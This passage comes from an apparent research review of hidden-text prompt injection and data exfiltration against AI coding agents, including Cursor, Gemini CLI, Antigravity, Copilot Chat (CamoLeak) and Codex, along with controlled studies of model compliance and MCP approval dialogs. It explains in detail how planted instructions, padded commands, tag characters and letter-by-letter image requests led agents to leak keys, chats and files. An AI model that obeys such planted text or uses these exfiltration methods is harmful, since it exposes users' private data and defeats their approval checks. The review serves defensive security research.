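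FireTail's results for Claude differ from Rehberger's, probably because FireTail tested Anthropic's own chat application, while Amazon Q and Windsurf sent text to Claude models through their own software. BeyondMachines lists Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot among the products that resisted the hidden text, and says they removed the tag characters. A filter in the chat application wouldn't protect people using Claude models through Amazon Q or Windsurf. Claims about whether "Claude" is vulnerable therefore mean little unless they name the product.

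Cursor and GitHub's argument that users are responsible works only for things users can see. It is fair to expect developers to read generated code before accepting it, but much less reasonable to expect them to find an instruction that neither the editor nor the code-hosting site displays. GitHub's later warning and filter suggest that the company came to see some of this as its own responsibility.

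### What one successful run can establish

A single success proves that hidden text could reach the model and change what that version of the product did, but it is very little evidence of how often this would happen. If an attack works one time in five, a researcher who tries it ten times has about an 89% chance of recording at least one success, and a video of that success looks the same as a video of an attack that always works. Rehberger mentions refusals but doesn't report how many attempts he made.

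Failed attacks are just as hard to interpret. In January 2026 FireTail tested a related method that hides an instruction behind an emoji. According to FireTail's *Peek a Boo 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026), it worked on Gemini, and on Grok at the second attempt, but not on the Meta, ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Claude assistants. If FireTail had tried only once, it would have counted Grok among the products that resisted. DeepSeek had been vulnerable to tag characters the previous year, but the two methods use different encodings, so the later result doesn't show that anyone had fixed the earlier problem.

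These reports also don't show how common such attacks are. Pillar, Rehberger and Trail of Bits all wrote their own test material, which is not evidence that criminals are using similar files.

The 2025 results do not measure today's exposure. Rehberger thought that newer models were getting better at reading invisible text, which would raise the risk unless they also got better at ignoring it. Reports of the general problem have continued. In July, Underhill (2026) described in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* how hidden text in Microsoft's project-management service could lead an agent to use the developer's permissions to reach sensitive data.

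*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a more recent, harmless test. In November, Howard gave Claude and Codex two versions of an algebra quiz and asked for worked answers. The printed pages looked the same, but one PDF also contained a sixth problem, invisible to readers, that software could extract. Both assistants solved it, even though they had noticed something peculiar about the document. An assistant that solves an extra equation may well refuse to do something far more harmful, such as sending out a password. But in late 2026, text that the user couldn't see could still change the task that two widely used assistants carried out.

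## Product demonstrations: data and commands that left unseen

An approval dialog should let a user stop a coding agent that has gone wrong, whatever misled it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers demonstrated two ways for data to get past this check. In some products, users approved an action without seeing the part that mattered. Other products sent the data when rendering an image, without asking for approval.

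### A message that seemed to contain only "Hi"

In April 2025 Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two MCP servers. One read and sent WhatsApp messages. The other represented an attacker's server and offered a tool that looked up a fact of the day. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) explains how the second server gained control of messages sent through the first.

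The attack needed only the fact tool's description, which contained an instruction to send WhatsApp messages to a different phone number and include the user's recent chats. Cursor had put this description in the model's context along with all the others, so the agent followed the instruction without calling the tool. Reading the description at installation would not have helped, because the server presented a harmless version first and switched to the malicious one the second time it started. Some applications show users a tool's description when they install it, but the researchers found that these applications did not announce later changes.

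Cursor still asked the user to confirm before it sent anything. In the confirmation dialog, the message field seemed to hold only the word "Hi". A long run of spaces after that word pushed the chat history past the right edge of the field. A user could scroll to it, but the field had no visible scrollbar, so nothing on the screen suggested there was more to read.

The dialog did show the altered recipient, but only as a phone number. A user who knew the friend's number by heart could have noticed the change and refused. Most people look up contacts by name, though, and the researchers thought the number would be hard to check. The stolen messages were not visible on the screen.

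Two days later the researchers added a version that didn't need a malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing the instructions. When the agent listed recent chats, it read the message and leaked the user's contacts. The researchers had to adapt their text to the format of the chat list and found this attack slightly harder than the first. They suggested that models may give less weight to a tool's output than to its description.

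In both versions the data left through WhatsApp, a service the user had connected on purpose. A firewall that blocked unfamiliar websites would have let the message through, and WhatsApp's encryption would have protected it on its way to the attacker. The confirmation dialog was the user's last chance to stop it. The post includes no reply from Cursor. Cursor has released several major versions since then, so the post is not good evidence about its current dialog.

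### A command that Gemini CLI ran without asking

Google released Gemini CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, on 25 June 2025. Two days later Tracebit, a company that sells decoys for detecting intruders, reported that the agent could run an attacker's command without showing it to the user.

Tracebit's test project contained a harmless Python program and a README file. The README held the full text of the GNU General Public License, a long and very common software licence, with instructions for the agent inserted in it, all in ordinary visible text. An experienced programmer would recognise the licence from its first few words and stop reading, but Gemini would process the whole file.

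When the user asked about the project, the agent first requested permission to run a simple text search on the README. Gemini CLI let users who approved a command also allow it for the rest of the session. Tracebit expected many people to do this with a search command, since the first search often doesn't find what they want.

The agent then issued a second command that began with the same search program and then sent the user's environment variables, possibly including passwords, to an outside server. Gemini CLI's check was too crude to detect the addition, so the tool treated the whole line as the search the user had already allowed and ran it without opening a dialog.

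Gemini CLI also printed every command it ran, including those it ran without asking for approval, so the user might have seen the theft on the screen after it happened. Tracebit hid the harmful part of the command here too, by putting a long run of blanks before it. If the search also returned some output, Gemini CLI displayed the search and left out everything after the blanks.

The crude check let the command run without giving the user a chance to refuse it, and the incomplete display then kept the user from noticing the theft and replacing the stolen passwords. If only the display had been fixed, the user would have learned of the theft after it happened. A better check alone would have brought up a dialog, but the user's safety would then have depended on whether that dialog showed the end of a long command.

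Google first gave the report a low severity rating, raised it sharply on 23 July, and fixed both problems in version 0.1.14, released two days later. When Tracebit repeated the attack on the new version, the harmful command was clearly visible, and Gemini CLI asked for approval of the extra programs the command used. Several other people had independently found at least the weakness in the check during the month before the fix, so it can't have been very hard to find.

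Google told Tracebit that the tool's security model centred on sandboxing, which means running the agent in an isolated environment, and that users who chose not to do this saw a constant red warning. Tracebit confirmed that the warning was on its screen during the test, but pointed out that running without a sandbox was the default, so many users would not have actively chosen it. A general warning also doesn't help users notice that a particular command has gone wrong.

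Tracebit also examined Codex and Claude, and neither appeared vulnerable. Both analysed commands more thoroughly before matching them against what the user had allowed, and their models seemed more resistant to the planted instructions.

### Cursor's install dialog

A link on a web page can open Cursor and propose installing an MCP server, which Cursor starts by running a command on the developer's computer. The developer uses the install dialog to decide whether to let a stranger's command run, and researchers have repeatedly found problems with that dialog since 2025.

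The first of these faults is CVE-2025-54133. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54133*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the dialog in Cursor versions up to 1.2 did not show the command's arguments, the words after a program's name that determine what it does. MCP servers often start through a general-purpose program such as Python, which can run almost anything, so a user who saw only "python" would have learned very little. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54133* (2025), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw as medium severity and fixed in version 1.3.

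Another fault came to light a few months later. *CVE-2025-64106*, a record in the open vulnerability database OSV, describes how a malicious link caused Cursor to show the wrong warning before it ran the attacker's command. Cursor fixed this in version 2.0. In December, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported what was probably the same problem. Researchers at the security company Cyata had made the dialog look like the one for Playwright, a tool for automating web browsers, while a different command ran. Cursor patched that within two days.

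In January 2026 the security company Proofpoint tested the install links again. Its *CursorJack* (2026) describes how a developer who clicked a link and accepted the dialog could end up running an attacker's command. Cursor closed the report as out of scope. That decision is easier to defend than some others in this history, because the dialog in the demonstration displayed the real command and the attack relied on persuading the developer to accept it.

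Six months later, Adversa AI's *The Cursor deeplink vulnerability* (2026) returned to the problem that version 1.3 was supposed to have solved. The dialog now included the arguments, but in a single-line text box. Adversa AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, filled the box with a harmless-looking word, a long run of tab characters and a second command. The user saw only the first word, but Cursor ran everything once the user approved. The harmless part was the Windows calculator, and the hidden part contacted an outside server.

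The repair had met the literal complaint in the 2025 record, since the arguments were in the dialog and a user could scroll to them. But it had not ensured that anyone would see them, so the result for someone reading the screen was much the same as before, and arguably worse. Missing arguments might make a developer wonder what the program was going to do, while a short, plausible argument misleads the developer about it.

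Adversa AI also built a link that looked like a request to review a colleague's code. Cursor did not examine the second link inside it and opened the install dialog. The dialog correctly stated that the user was about to install a server, named "GitHub". The link disguised the reason for the dialog, and the cut-off text box again hid the command. An attentive user could have stopped because an installation is unexpected during a code review.

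Cursor closed both reports as duplicates. In its reply about the text box, it gave the root cause as "single-line text box rendering that enables content to scroll out of view" and dated the original report to 27 April 2026. Closing a duplicate is normal practice and doesn't mean the company rejected the finding. But the attack still worked in version 3.9.8, then the latest, when Adversa AI tried it again on 15 July, eleven weeks after the original report.

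The researchers acknowledged that such a link gives an attacker only a modest advantage over an ordinary phishing page or a malicious extension, because the victim still has to click and approve. They were concerned about the damage a single successful attack could do, since a developer's computer often holds source code and the credentials for a company's cloud services.

The text box may still have this fault. Cursor does not appear to have announced a repair as of early December 2026, but it has been rebuilding the surrounding screens. In August, Aditya_Kumar (2026) reported on Cursor's forum, in *MCP Installation Deeplink broken*, that install links no longer opened the install screen in version 3.15.6. Claude, which the user had asked for a diagnosis, traced the problem to a new settings page that lacked the component for displaying the proposed server. A reply said version 3.15.12 had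 fixed this, though Cursor's download page was apparently still offering 3.15.6. Nobody in the thread mentioned long commands, so the restored screen may wrap them or may still cut them off. Until someone publishes a new test, developers can't be sure that the dialog shows them everything.

Other coding tools also respond to links. Adversa AI's survey found that VS Code and Windsurf accept links that propose installing a server, while Codex's links only fill in a prompt for the user to send. The survey didn't test whether these products' dialogs cut off long commands, so the finding about the text box fault applies only to Cursor.

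### A script that the dialog named but did not show

A dialog can display a complete command and still give the user almost no information. *Nothing to See Here* (Padilla Soqui, 2026) describes an example in Google's coding product Antigravity. Straiker, the AI security company where Padilla Soqui works, had connected Antigravity's agent to an email inbox and asked it to check recent messages and take care of them. One message, supposedly about a company backup, contained a request for a program that would find private keys on the computer and upload them.

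Antigravity handled a direct version of this request well. When the agent tried to pack and upload the files with separate commands, Antigravity asked the user to approve each one. The user could see which key files the agent was about to pack and where it would send them, and Antigravity warned that the action looked unsafe.

The result changed when the agent put the same steps in a script and asked to run it. The prompt showed the script's name and location and an option to always allow it, but not the files, the destination or the warning. After the user approved, the script uploaded the keys. The agent's closing summary described the upload and its destination, too late for the user to prevent it. Padilla Soqui uses two names for the script, so the exact order of events is slightly uncertain, but his account of what the prompt left out is consistent.

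This display had a different fault from Cursor's text box, where a long argument ran off the edge. The harmful steps were in a separate file that the prompt only pointed to, so a wider field would not have revealed them. An attentive user could have opened that file before approving, and the script's name at least showed that there was something to open. Cursor showed a single word followed by blank space, which gave no such clue.

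Padilla Soqui concludes that the approval prompt has become another piece of model output that an attacker can control, but his evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The prompt gave the script's name and path accurately, and Antigravity's warning about the direct commands was also accurate. The attacker gained control over whether the agent ran commands directly or put them in a script, and Antigravity's prompt revealed much less when they were in a script. This is still a serious weakness, because agents routinely write and run scripts for legitimate reasons.

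Straiker reported the problem on 13 July 2026. Google classed it as a duplicate on 31 July and acknowledged the report again a week later, after seeing a draft of the article. The published timeline doesn't include a fix.

### How drawing a picture can send data

In every case so far, the agent ran a command or used a tool. But an application can also send data just by displaying the agent's answer.

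When an application displays an image from another website, it requests the image from that site's server. The request contains the image's full address, which can carry extra text. If the address ends in `?note=Hi`, the server receives the word "Hi" and normally records it in a log. The server can return any image, including a single transparent pixel.

A language model can write such an address as part of its answer, because Markdown uses plain text to place images. If planted instructions lead the model to put a password in the address, the application sends the password as soon as it displays the answer. The application is only formatting text, and the model hasn't made a tool call, so nothing triggers an approval dialog.

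Data can also leave in hidden text like that in an approval dialog, as an older flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, showed. In 2024 Rehberger demonstrated that a malicious email could make Copilot collect information from the user's other messages and write it in tag characters inside a link that still looked harmless. When the user clicked the link, the browser sent the whole address, including the hidden part, to the attacker's server. Attacks that use an image instead of a link don't need a click. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time Rehberger published it that August.

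### Cursor's diagrams

Cursor can display diagrams written in Mermaid, a language in which text such as "User --> Computer" becomes two boxes joined by an arrow. In Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE*, Rehberger reports that a box could also contain an image from an outside website, and that Cursor fetched the image without the user's approval.

Rehberger then wrote a short C program with instructions for the agent in a comment, and asked Cursor to explain the file. In one test, the agent searched the project for API keys. In another, it retrieved its "memories", the notes that Cursor had stored about the developer. Each time, it put what it found into the address of an image and included that image in a diagram. When Cursor drew the diagram, the data arrived in his server's log.

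The user had very little chance to intervene. Rehberger noted that with some other image attacks, a person can watch a suspiciously long address appear as the model writes it. Here the diagram appeared already finished, and by then Cursor had made the request.

Rehberger reported the flaw, CVE-2025-54132, on 30 June 2025. Cursor resolved it within a week and included the fix in version 1.3, available from 29 July. But Enginsight's *CVE-2025-61589*, a copy of a later vulnerability record, lists other ways to make a diagram fetch an image in versions up to 1.6. Version 1.3 also added the missing arguments to the install dialog. Each fix closed the reported case but left a closely related one open.

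Embrace The Red's *Cline* reported a weakness similar to Cursor's in Cline, a coding agent with more than two million downloads. Cline displayed Markdown images from any website in its chat box, so planted instructions could make it send out the contents of a sensitive file on the developer's machine.

### Spelling out a secret with GitHub's own images

GitHub had already responded to a similar report about Copilot Chat in 2024 by stopping the assistant from displaying images from untrusted websites, according to Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat*. A content security policy also protected the version of Copilot Chat on GitHub's website. This policy lists the places from which a browser may load a page's images and other material, and GitHub's list excludes sites it doesn't own.

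Omer Mayraz's attack on Copilot Chat, which began with a hidden comment, got past the protections of Camo, the service GitHub uses to display outside images in README files. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* is his account of the method. Camo fetches an image from its original site and passes it on, so the reader's browser contacts only GitHub. Each Camo address carries a cryptographic signature that only GitHub can produce. An attacker can't add a stolen password to a valid address, because the signature would no longer match.

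Mayraz realised he didn't need to add anything. Before the attack, he had GitHub create a separate signed address for each letter and symbol, all leading to his own server. The hidden comment instructed Copilot to spell out private text by displaying the matching images in order. To send "Hi", for instance, Copilot would display the image for "H" and then the one for "i". Mayraz could read the word from the order in which the two requests reached his server. Each image was a single transparent dot, so the user saw nothing unusual in the chat.

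Copilot conveyed the private data through its choice of which address to request next, and the addresses themselves contained none of it. With 64 prepared addresses, each request can convey six bits (2^6 = 64). A 40-character key would take 40 requests. This is a slow way to copy a large project, but it was fast enough for the keys and bug reports that Mayraz extracted.

He had also tried a simpler version, in which Copilot put private text into an ordinary link that the user had to click. The images needed no click, and they worked on anyone who visited the page and asked Copilot about it, since Copilot acted with that person's permissions.

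GitHub told Mayraz that it had fixed the problem as of 14 August 2025. It did so by turning off images in Copilot Chat altogether. The attack became public on 8 October, according to *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in the OECD's record of AI incidents.

### The same flaw in 2026

By 2026 researchers had reported this kind of leak in many products, and it continued to appear in new ones. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14898* (2026), published on 6 July, describes one in OpenAI's Codex desktop app for macOS. The app automatically fetched images from outside websites when they appeared in a response. An attacker could plant instructions in something Codex read, such as the output of a connected tool, and lead the model to write an image address containing API keys or source code. The app then sent out that data when it fetched the image, without the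 user clicking anything.

The Codex case used plain Markdown images, the method that GitHub had blocked in Copilot Chat two years earlier, and needed no diagram or set of signed addresses. Each new application that displays a model's answers needs its own protection against this problem, and a company with long experience of it in one product can apparently still miss it in another.

In *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, Willison described in May 2026 a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work. The agent could email the user's own inbox without approval, and the message could contain external images that the mail program fetched when the user opened it. The image addresses could carry links for downloading the user's private files. A check on the recipient would have found nothing wrong, because the email went only to the person who already owned the data.

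### Why the two problems need different repairs

A complete dialog would have helped against the first group of attacks. If Cursor had displayed the whole WhatsApp message, an attentive user would have seen the chat history and refused. Such a user would also have refused the install command if it had been shown in full, and the Antigravity script if the prompt had included its contents. For Gemini CLI, Google also had to make sure a dialog appeared.

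It would not have stopped the image requests, because Cursor's Mermaid diagrams, Copilot Chat and the Codex app all sent data without showing a dialog. Showing the full address of each image afterwards would help an investigator, but the data would already have been sent.

An application could ask the user to approve each outside image before fetching it. The dialog would need to show the complete address, because in Rehberger's 2024 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the user chose to click but part of the address was invisible. CamoLeak would be harder still for a reviewer to catch. Every address was valid and contained no private data, so a person would have had to approve dozens of nearly identical requests and notice that their order spelled something.

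Limits on automatic requests are more promising, but their details matter. The most common limit is a list of approved websites. Willison's collection, *41 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, includes several cases in which the list was too broad. Superhuman, an email application, allowed images from the domain that hosts Google Forms. A form there can record data from a simple request, so an attacker could create one and read what arrived. Salesforce's list still included an expired domain, which researchers bought. In EchoLeak, a separate flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed in 2025, the list included a Teams address that would forward a request to any other site.

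These lists identified who owned a domain, but people other than the owner could also receive data through it. Anthropic restricted the network access of Claude Cowork, another agent for office work, to certain domains, including Anthropic's own. In January 2026, researchers at PromptArmor got the agent to upload files to Anthropic's service using an attacker's account, where the attacker could collect them.

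Another limit stops the model from visiting addresses it makes up. Anthropic's web-fetching tool for the Claude chat application visited only addresses that came from the user, a search, or a page it had already fetched. This blocked the simplest attack, in which the model adds private data to the end of an address. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a way around the limit. Paul built a website with a separate link for each letter and led Claude through the links to spell out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem internally, stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetched.

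Paul's attack used a web-fetching tool and CamoLeak used images, but both defeated the protection by letting the model choose among addresses that an attacker had prepared. A rule that checks each address separately will not catch this, because every address passes. The application has to prevent the attacker from supplying the addresses, or stop making the requests.

GitHub switched off images in Copilot Chat. This was the bluntest of the repairs but probably the best for that product, since conversations about code rarely need images from other websites. Cursor could likewise stop its diagrams from loading outside content and still show their boxes and arrows. Blocking images is harder to justify in an email program, because people expect to see the images in their messages.

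Restrictions on image requests would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack, though, because the user wanted the agent to send messages through WhatsApp. Only the contents and the recipient were wrong, and the user needed to see both before approving.

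## Controlled tests of models and approval views

The product demonstrations prove that hidden text has misled coding agents, but not how often or under which conditions. Controlled tests can help answer these questions because researchers repeat one task many times and change one thing at a time. Two such studies appeared in 2026. One measured how often models acted on invisible instructions, and the other compared what MCP delivers to a model with what a person would see before approving a tool.

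### A quiz with a second, invisible answer

Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, gave five models 30 trivia questions, each with an invisible instruction to give a particular wrong answer, such as "Reply VIOLET". The test counted a model as complying if its response contained the hidden word and not the correct answer. The instructions were harmless, so the test measured whether models would act on invisible text but not whether they would follow a harmful instruction, such as one to steal a password.

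Graves wrote the instructions in two encodings, tag characters and zero-width binary. "Reply VIOLET" takes 12 tag characters, or 96 characters in zero-width binary.

The models also received different amounts of help. In some runs, they had no hint that the question contained anything unusual. In others, the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message, included a note. The note either named the invisible characters and said they encoded an instruction, or explained exactly how to decode them. In the last version, the model had the full decoding rules and the hidden text began with an order to ignore all previous instructions.

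Graves ran every combination with and without a tool for running Python code, usually 90 times each. The tests produced 8,308 answers, including some to ordinary questions used as a control. The table shows how often each model followed the hidden instruction, averaged over all four hint levels. The last two columns combine the runs with and without the tool.

| Model | Tools off | Tools on | Zero-width binary | Tag characters |
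|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

The Python tool made a large difference to every model except GPT-4o-mini. Models have difficulty turning invisible characters back into letters unaided, but a line or two of code can do it. The answers that complied typically contained such code. Coding agents can nearly always run code, so the tools-on column is closer to their situation.

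Graves's text also includes a "tools ON" ranking of the models, but its figures, such as 47.4% for Sonnet and 25.0% for Haiku, are lower than the tools-on rates in Graves's table. They are close to the average of the tools-off and tools-on rates, so the ranking is probably mislabeled and the table is more reliable.

### How much depended on the hints

Hints had a larger effect than the averages indicate. Without hints, each model complied at most 1.1% of the time when it had no tools, and between 0% and 11% of the time when it had them. With both tools and hints, Opus followed the instructions encoded in tag characters every time, and GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions encoded in zero-width binary.

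Graves treats the runs with hints as a measure of whether models can decode invisible text, and the runs without hints as a measure of whether they do so on their own. That seems right, because a stranger who posts a GitHub issue can't write in the developer's system prompt. A model whose developer has told it about a hidden instruction also has some reason to think it should follow that instruction.

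The rates without hints are therefore the better guide to an attack by a stranger, but 11% is not negligible. If ten agents read the same file and each had an 11% chance of complying, at least one would comply about 69% of the time. The 11% figure comes from only ten of 90 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 19%.

An attacker can also supply a hint. In Rehberger's tests of Amp and Amazon Q, a short visible phrase before the hidden text made the attack more likely to work. Graves put hints only in the system prompt, so we don't know how well they work inside the attacker's own text. The rate for such an attack may lie somewhere in the very wide range between the results with and without hints.

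Graves mentions a dishonest MCP server putting decoding rules in a tool description as a realistic route, but a model should give the rules less weight there than in a developer's system prompt. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises AI companies' own documents, which give high authority to a developer's system prompt and none to a tool description from an MCP server. Models don't always follow this ranking, but it is a reason not to apply Graves's highest rates to poisoned tool descriptions.

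The order to ignore previous instructions had mixed effects. Compliance fell from 32.0% to 23.9% for Opus and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 43.7% to 59.6% for Sonnet. Graves suggests that Sonnet may respond more strongly to forceful wording. However, the comparison seems uneven, because every run with the order included full decoding rules, while the average without it appears to include runs with partial hints or none. GPT-5.2's results support this reading. It followed about 70% of the hinted zero-width instructions when it had tools and almost none otherwise, which averages to 11.6% over all the runs without the order, close to the reported 11.8%. Sonnet's increase may therefore come from the full decoding rules rather than the wording.

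The automatic scoring was also imperfect, marking only 62% to 90% of answers correct on ordinary questions with no hidden text, depending on the condition. Graves attributes the lower scores with tools on to long answers that the scoring program handled badly, rather than to a lack of knowledge. The same problem could have caused the program to miss some compliance, so small differences in the table don't mean much, but it is very unlikely to explain a jump from 0.8% to 49.2%.

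### Why a weaker model can look safer

The two companies' models differed in which encoding they followed. GPT-5.2 almost never followed instructions in tag characters, while Opus followed them much more often than those in zero-width binary. Graves suspects that the companies' tokenizers treat the characters differently, but did not inspect the tokenizers. A simpler possible explanation for GPT-5.2's result is that OpenAI removed the tag characters before they reached the model, as Rehberger had reported it doing in 2025. If so, GPT-5.2 never received the instruction, and its 0.1% rate reflects OpenAI's filtering rather than the model's response to tag characters.

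GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the five models, may have scored low because it failed to decode the text. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary prompt injection against agents, an automated judge found that attacks had compromised 33.8% of GPT-4o-mini's runs and 8.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. In Graves's test with tools on, the order was reversed, with 1.6% for GPT-4o-mini and 49.2% for Haiku. The tasks were too different to compare the percentages directly, but the reversal suggests that GPT-4o-mini was safe from invisible text mainly because it couldn't read it. A more capable model can read the text, so it has to recognise that it shouldn't obey it.

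All five of Graves's models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with the leading models of late 2026. *INFUSE*, from October, tests some newer models, but not with invisible text. Its judge found 19.6% of attacked runs compromised across all models. The highest rate was 41.9%, for a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so that figure is not evidence of resistance. Howard's algebra quiz in November used hidden text with current assistants, but the test was small and covered two products.

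Benchmarks have generally neglected hidden text. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) compared nine sets of prompt-injection tests and found that most concentrated on attacks that users could see and read. A model can therefore score well on several of them without being tested on instructions hidden from its user.

### An approval view simulated in code

Rashidi examined what a person sees before approving an MCP tool. The experiment used a malicious test server and a test client that exchanged real MCP messages. Rashidi tried eight ways of planting instructions in five places where a server can supply text: tool descriptions, tool input specifications, tool names, error messages, and descriptions that change after the user approves them.

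For each technique, Rashidi checked whether the planted text reached the part of the client's data that an agent would pass to its model, and it did for all eight. A simple keyword filter then flagged the text only if it contained both a commanding phrase, such as "you must", and a sensitive term, such as "password". Finally, a program produced a version of the text for human review and checked whether the planted part was missing from it.

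| How the server planted the text | Filter missed it | Absent from review view |
|---|---|---|
| Plain order in a tool's description | No | No |
| Description that changes how another tool is used | No | No |
| Tag characters in a tool's description | Yes | Yes |
| Request for private data in an input's description | Yes | No |
| Unsafe default value for an input | Yes | No |
| Tool with the same name as a trusted one | Yes | No |
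| Error message with false recovery steps | No | No |
| Description changed after approval | No | No |

The filter missed four techniques for different reasons. The two that used input specifications read like settings rather than orders. The copied tool name contained no instruction, and the tag characters contained none of the ordinary letters in the filter's word lists. The filter caught the other four techniques and flagged none of 25 harmless descriptions that Rashidi wrote for comparison, so it was not uniformly too lenient or too strict.

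The review result is weaker than it looks, because the study used no human reviewers or real dialogs. Rashidi simulated the review view by deleting invisible characters from the text, so anything written entirely in tag characters was bound to be missing. The experiment shows what follows if a dialog hides these characters, but doesn't test whether any particular dialog does. Rashidi acknowledges that the study is not an audit of any product.

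The simulated view also showed more than many real ones do, because it displayed every ordinary letter. It had no fixed width, no collapsed sections and no summary in place of the full description. Cursor's dialogs hid plain text behind long runs of blanks, but the simulated view would have shown that text. One technique in eight stayed hidden in the simulated view, and the share could be higher in a product that cuts off long text or lower in one that marks invisible characters.

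Rashidi repeated the experiment with three Python libraries for building MCP servers and got the same results for all eight techniques. This is good evidence that the planted text did not depend on a bug in one server library to get through. The libraries are not fully independent, though, because two belong to the same official software kit and the third uses that kit's message formats. More importantly, Rashidi changed the server library but kept the same filter and review view throughout, so the results don't show how approval dialogs differ between applications.

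Only one of the eight techniques tested whether the protocol requires renewed approval, because only that one changed a tool after the user had approved it. As in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, MCP did not require the client to ask again, but an application can add its own check for changed descriptions.

### What real products display

Rashidi predicts that real dialogs will hide tag characters because no mainstream terminal, chat program or editor panel has a font that draws them. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) claims only that virtually no font does. Even without such a font, an application can mark these characters for the user, because Unicode's advice to hide them is only a default.

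VS Code has a setting that highlights invisible characters in its editor, and GitHub's file warning and Windsurf's preview pane also revealed the presence of hidden text. The claim that these characters are invisible holds for software that does not handle them specially, but not for every mainstream editor.

However, a warning in the editor may not help with the approval dialog, which is a separate display even in the same program. A developer who approves a tool server may never open its description in the editor. Rashidi did not know of any mainstream MCP client whose approval view marks these characters, but this is not a test result.

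*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang et al., 2026) examined the approval dialogs of seven applications. In November 2025, Huang and colleagues connected the applications to test servers, offered them tools with varying numbers and lengths of inputs, and took screenshots of the dialogs. Only Cline displayed all the inputs and their values prominently. Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Continue and Gemini CLI showed some of them or required scrolling. Cursor and Langflow got the lowest rating because their dialogs hid or cut off inputs or required extensive scrolling.

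One test tool supposedly added two numbers. Its description included instructions for the model to read private files and put their contents in an extra input labelled as a side note. In a test in Cursor, the model read the files and passed on their contents, while the user saw only a request to add numbers.

The study by Huang and colleagues is better evidence about products than a simulated view, but it concerns a different problem. They wrote their instructions in ordinary letters and judged how well each dialog displayed a tool's inputs. They didn't test whether the dialogs would mark tag characters in a description. All seven applications have also changed since November 2025. Someone could test Rashidi's prediction directly by installing the same tag-character description in several current products and taking screenshots.

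*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined the code of 1,723 applications on GitHub that connect to MCP servers. Only 37.2% stopped for approval before running a tool, while 90.8% kept some kind of log. More accurate approval dialogs would not help users of the other 62.8% unless developers first added an approval step. The study counts every application equally, however many people use it, so most developers may still use tools that require approval.

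### Delivery is not obedience

Rashidi's experiment did not measure what any model did with the text, so its eight deliveries out of eight are not a success rate for attacks. For an attack to succeed, a model that can decode the planted text must also treat it as an instruction rather than as material to read, and the surrounding program must then run the resulting tool call, perhaps after asking the user. Without hints, most of Graves's runs ended with the model answering the trivia question.

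Damianakis and Psounis make the same separation in their classification of prompt injections. They count hiding text from people as part of how an attack reaches the model, and classify separately the wording meant to change the model's behaviour. In the public competitions whose results they collected, only about 2% of the distinct attacks achieved their goal. But an attacker can keep trying until something works and then use only that version, so the low success rate doesn't make a successful attack unlikely.

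A small experiment shows that hidden text delivered in the same way can lead to different outcomes. In *When Skills Lie*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) added a hidden HTML comment to a skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The comment contained instructions for the model to inspect the computer's settings, read password files and send data to an outside address. The user asked only for help formatting some code.

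DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air both proposed at least one of the hidden actions. When the researchers added a short warning to treat skills as untrusted, both models stopped and reported the suspicious text instead. The comment reached the models with or without the warning, and the warning didn't change what the reviewer could see. The results give one outcome for each model and condition, so we can't tell how reliable the warning is. The researchers also counted a proposed tool call as a success without running it.

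Whether a model follows an injection can also depend on how a program prepares the page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models on 100 injections from real websites, drawn from a collection in which 87% were invisible to visitors. Each model summarised each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed 3.9% of the injections when they received plain text, but only 1.1% when they received the HTML. This is possibly because removing the markup also removes signs that a sentence was hidden, so it looks like part of the article. The models were only summarising pages, and many of the injections were meant to stop automated copying, so these rates don't measure how often a coding agent would run a harmful command.

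The application also matters, though its effect is hard to separate from the model's. Huang and colleagues tried four attacks in each of seven applications. Of the 28 combinations, they judged 5 to be full successes, 7 partial successes and 16 failures. Cursor accounted for four of the five full successes. The researchers concluded that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, reasoning that they had used the same Claude model everywhere except in Gemini CLI. But according to their list of test conditions, Cursor ran several models under its default setting and Langflow ran a different Claude model. Cursor's results could therefore come partly from the models it used. Some attacks also failed because of technical limits rather than good judgment. According to the researchers, the misleading-link attack failed in Claude Code and Gemini CLI because those terminal programs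 couldn't produce such links.

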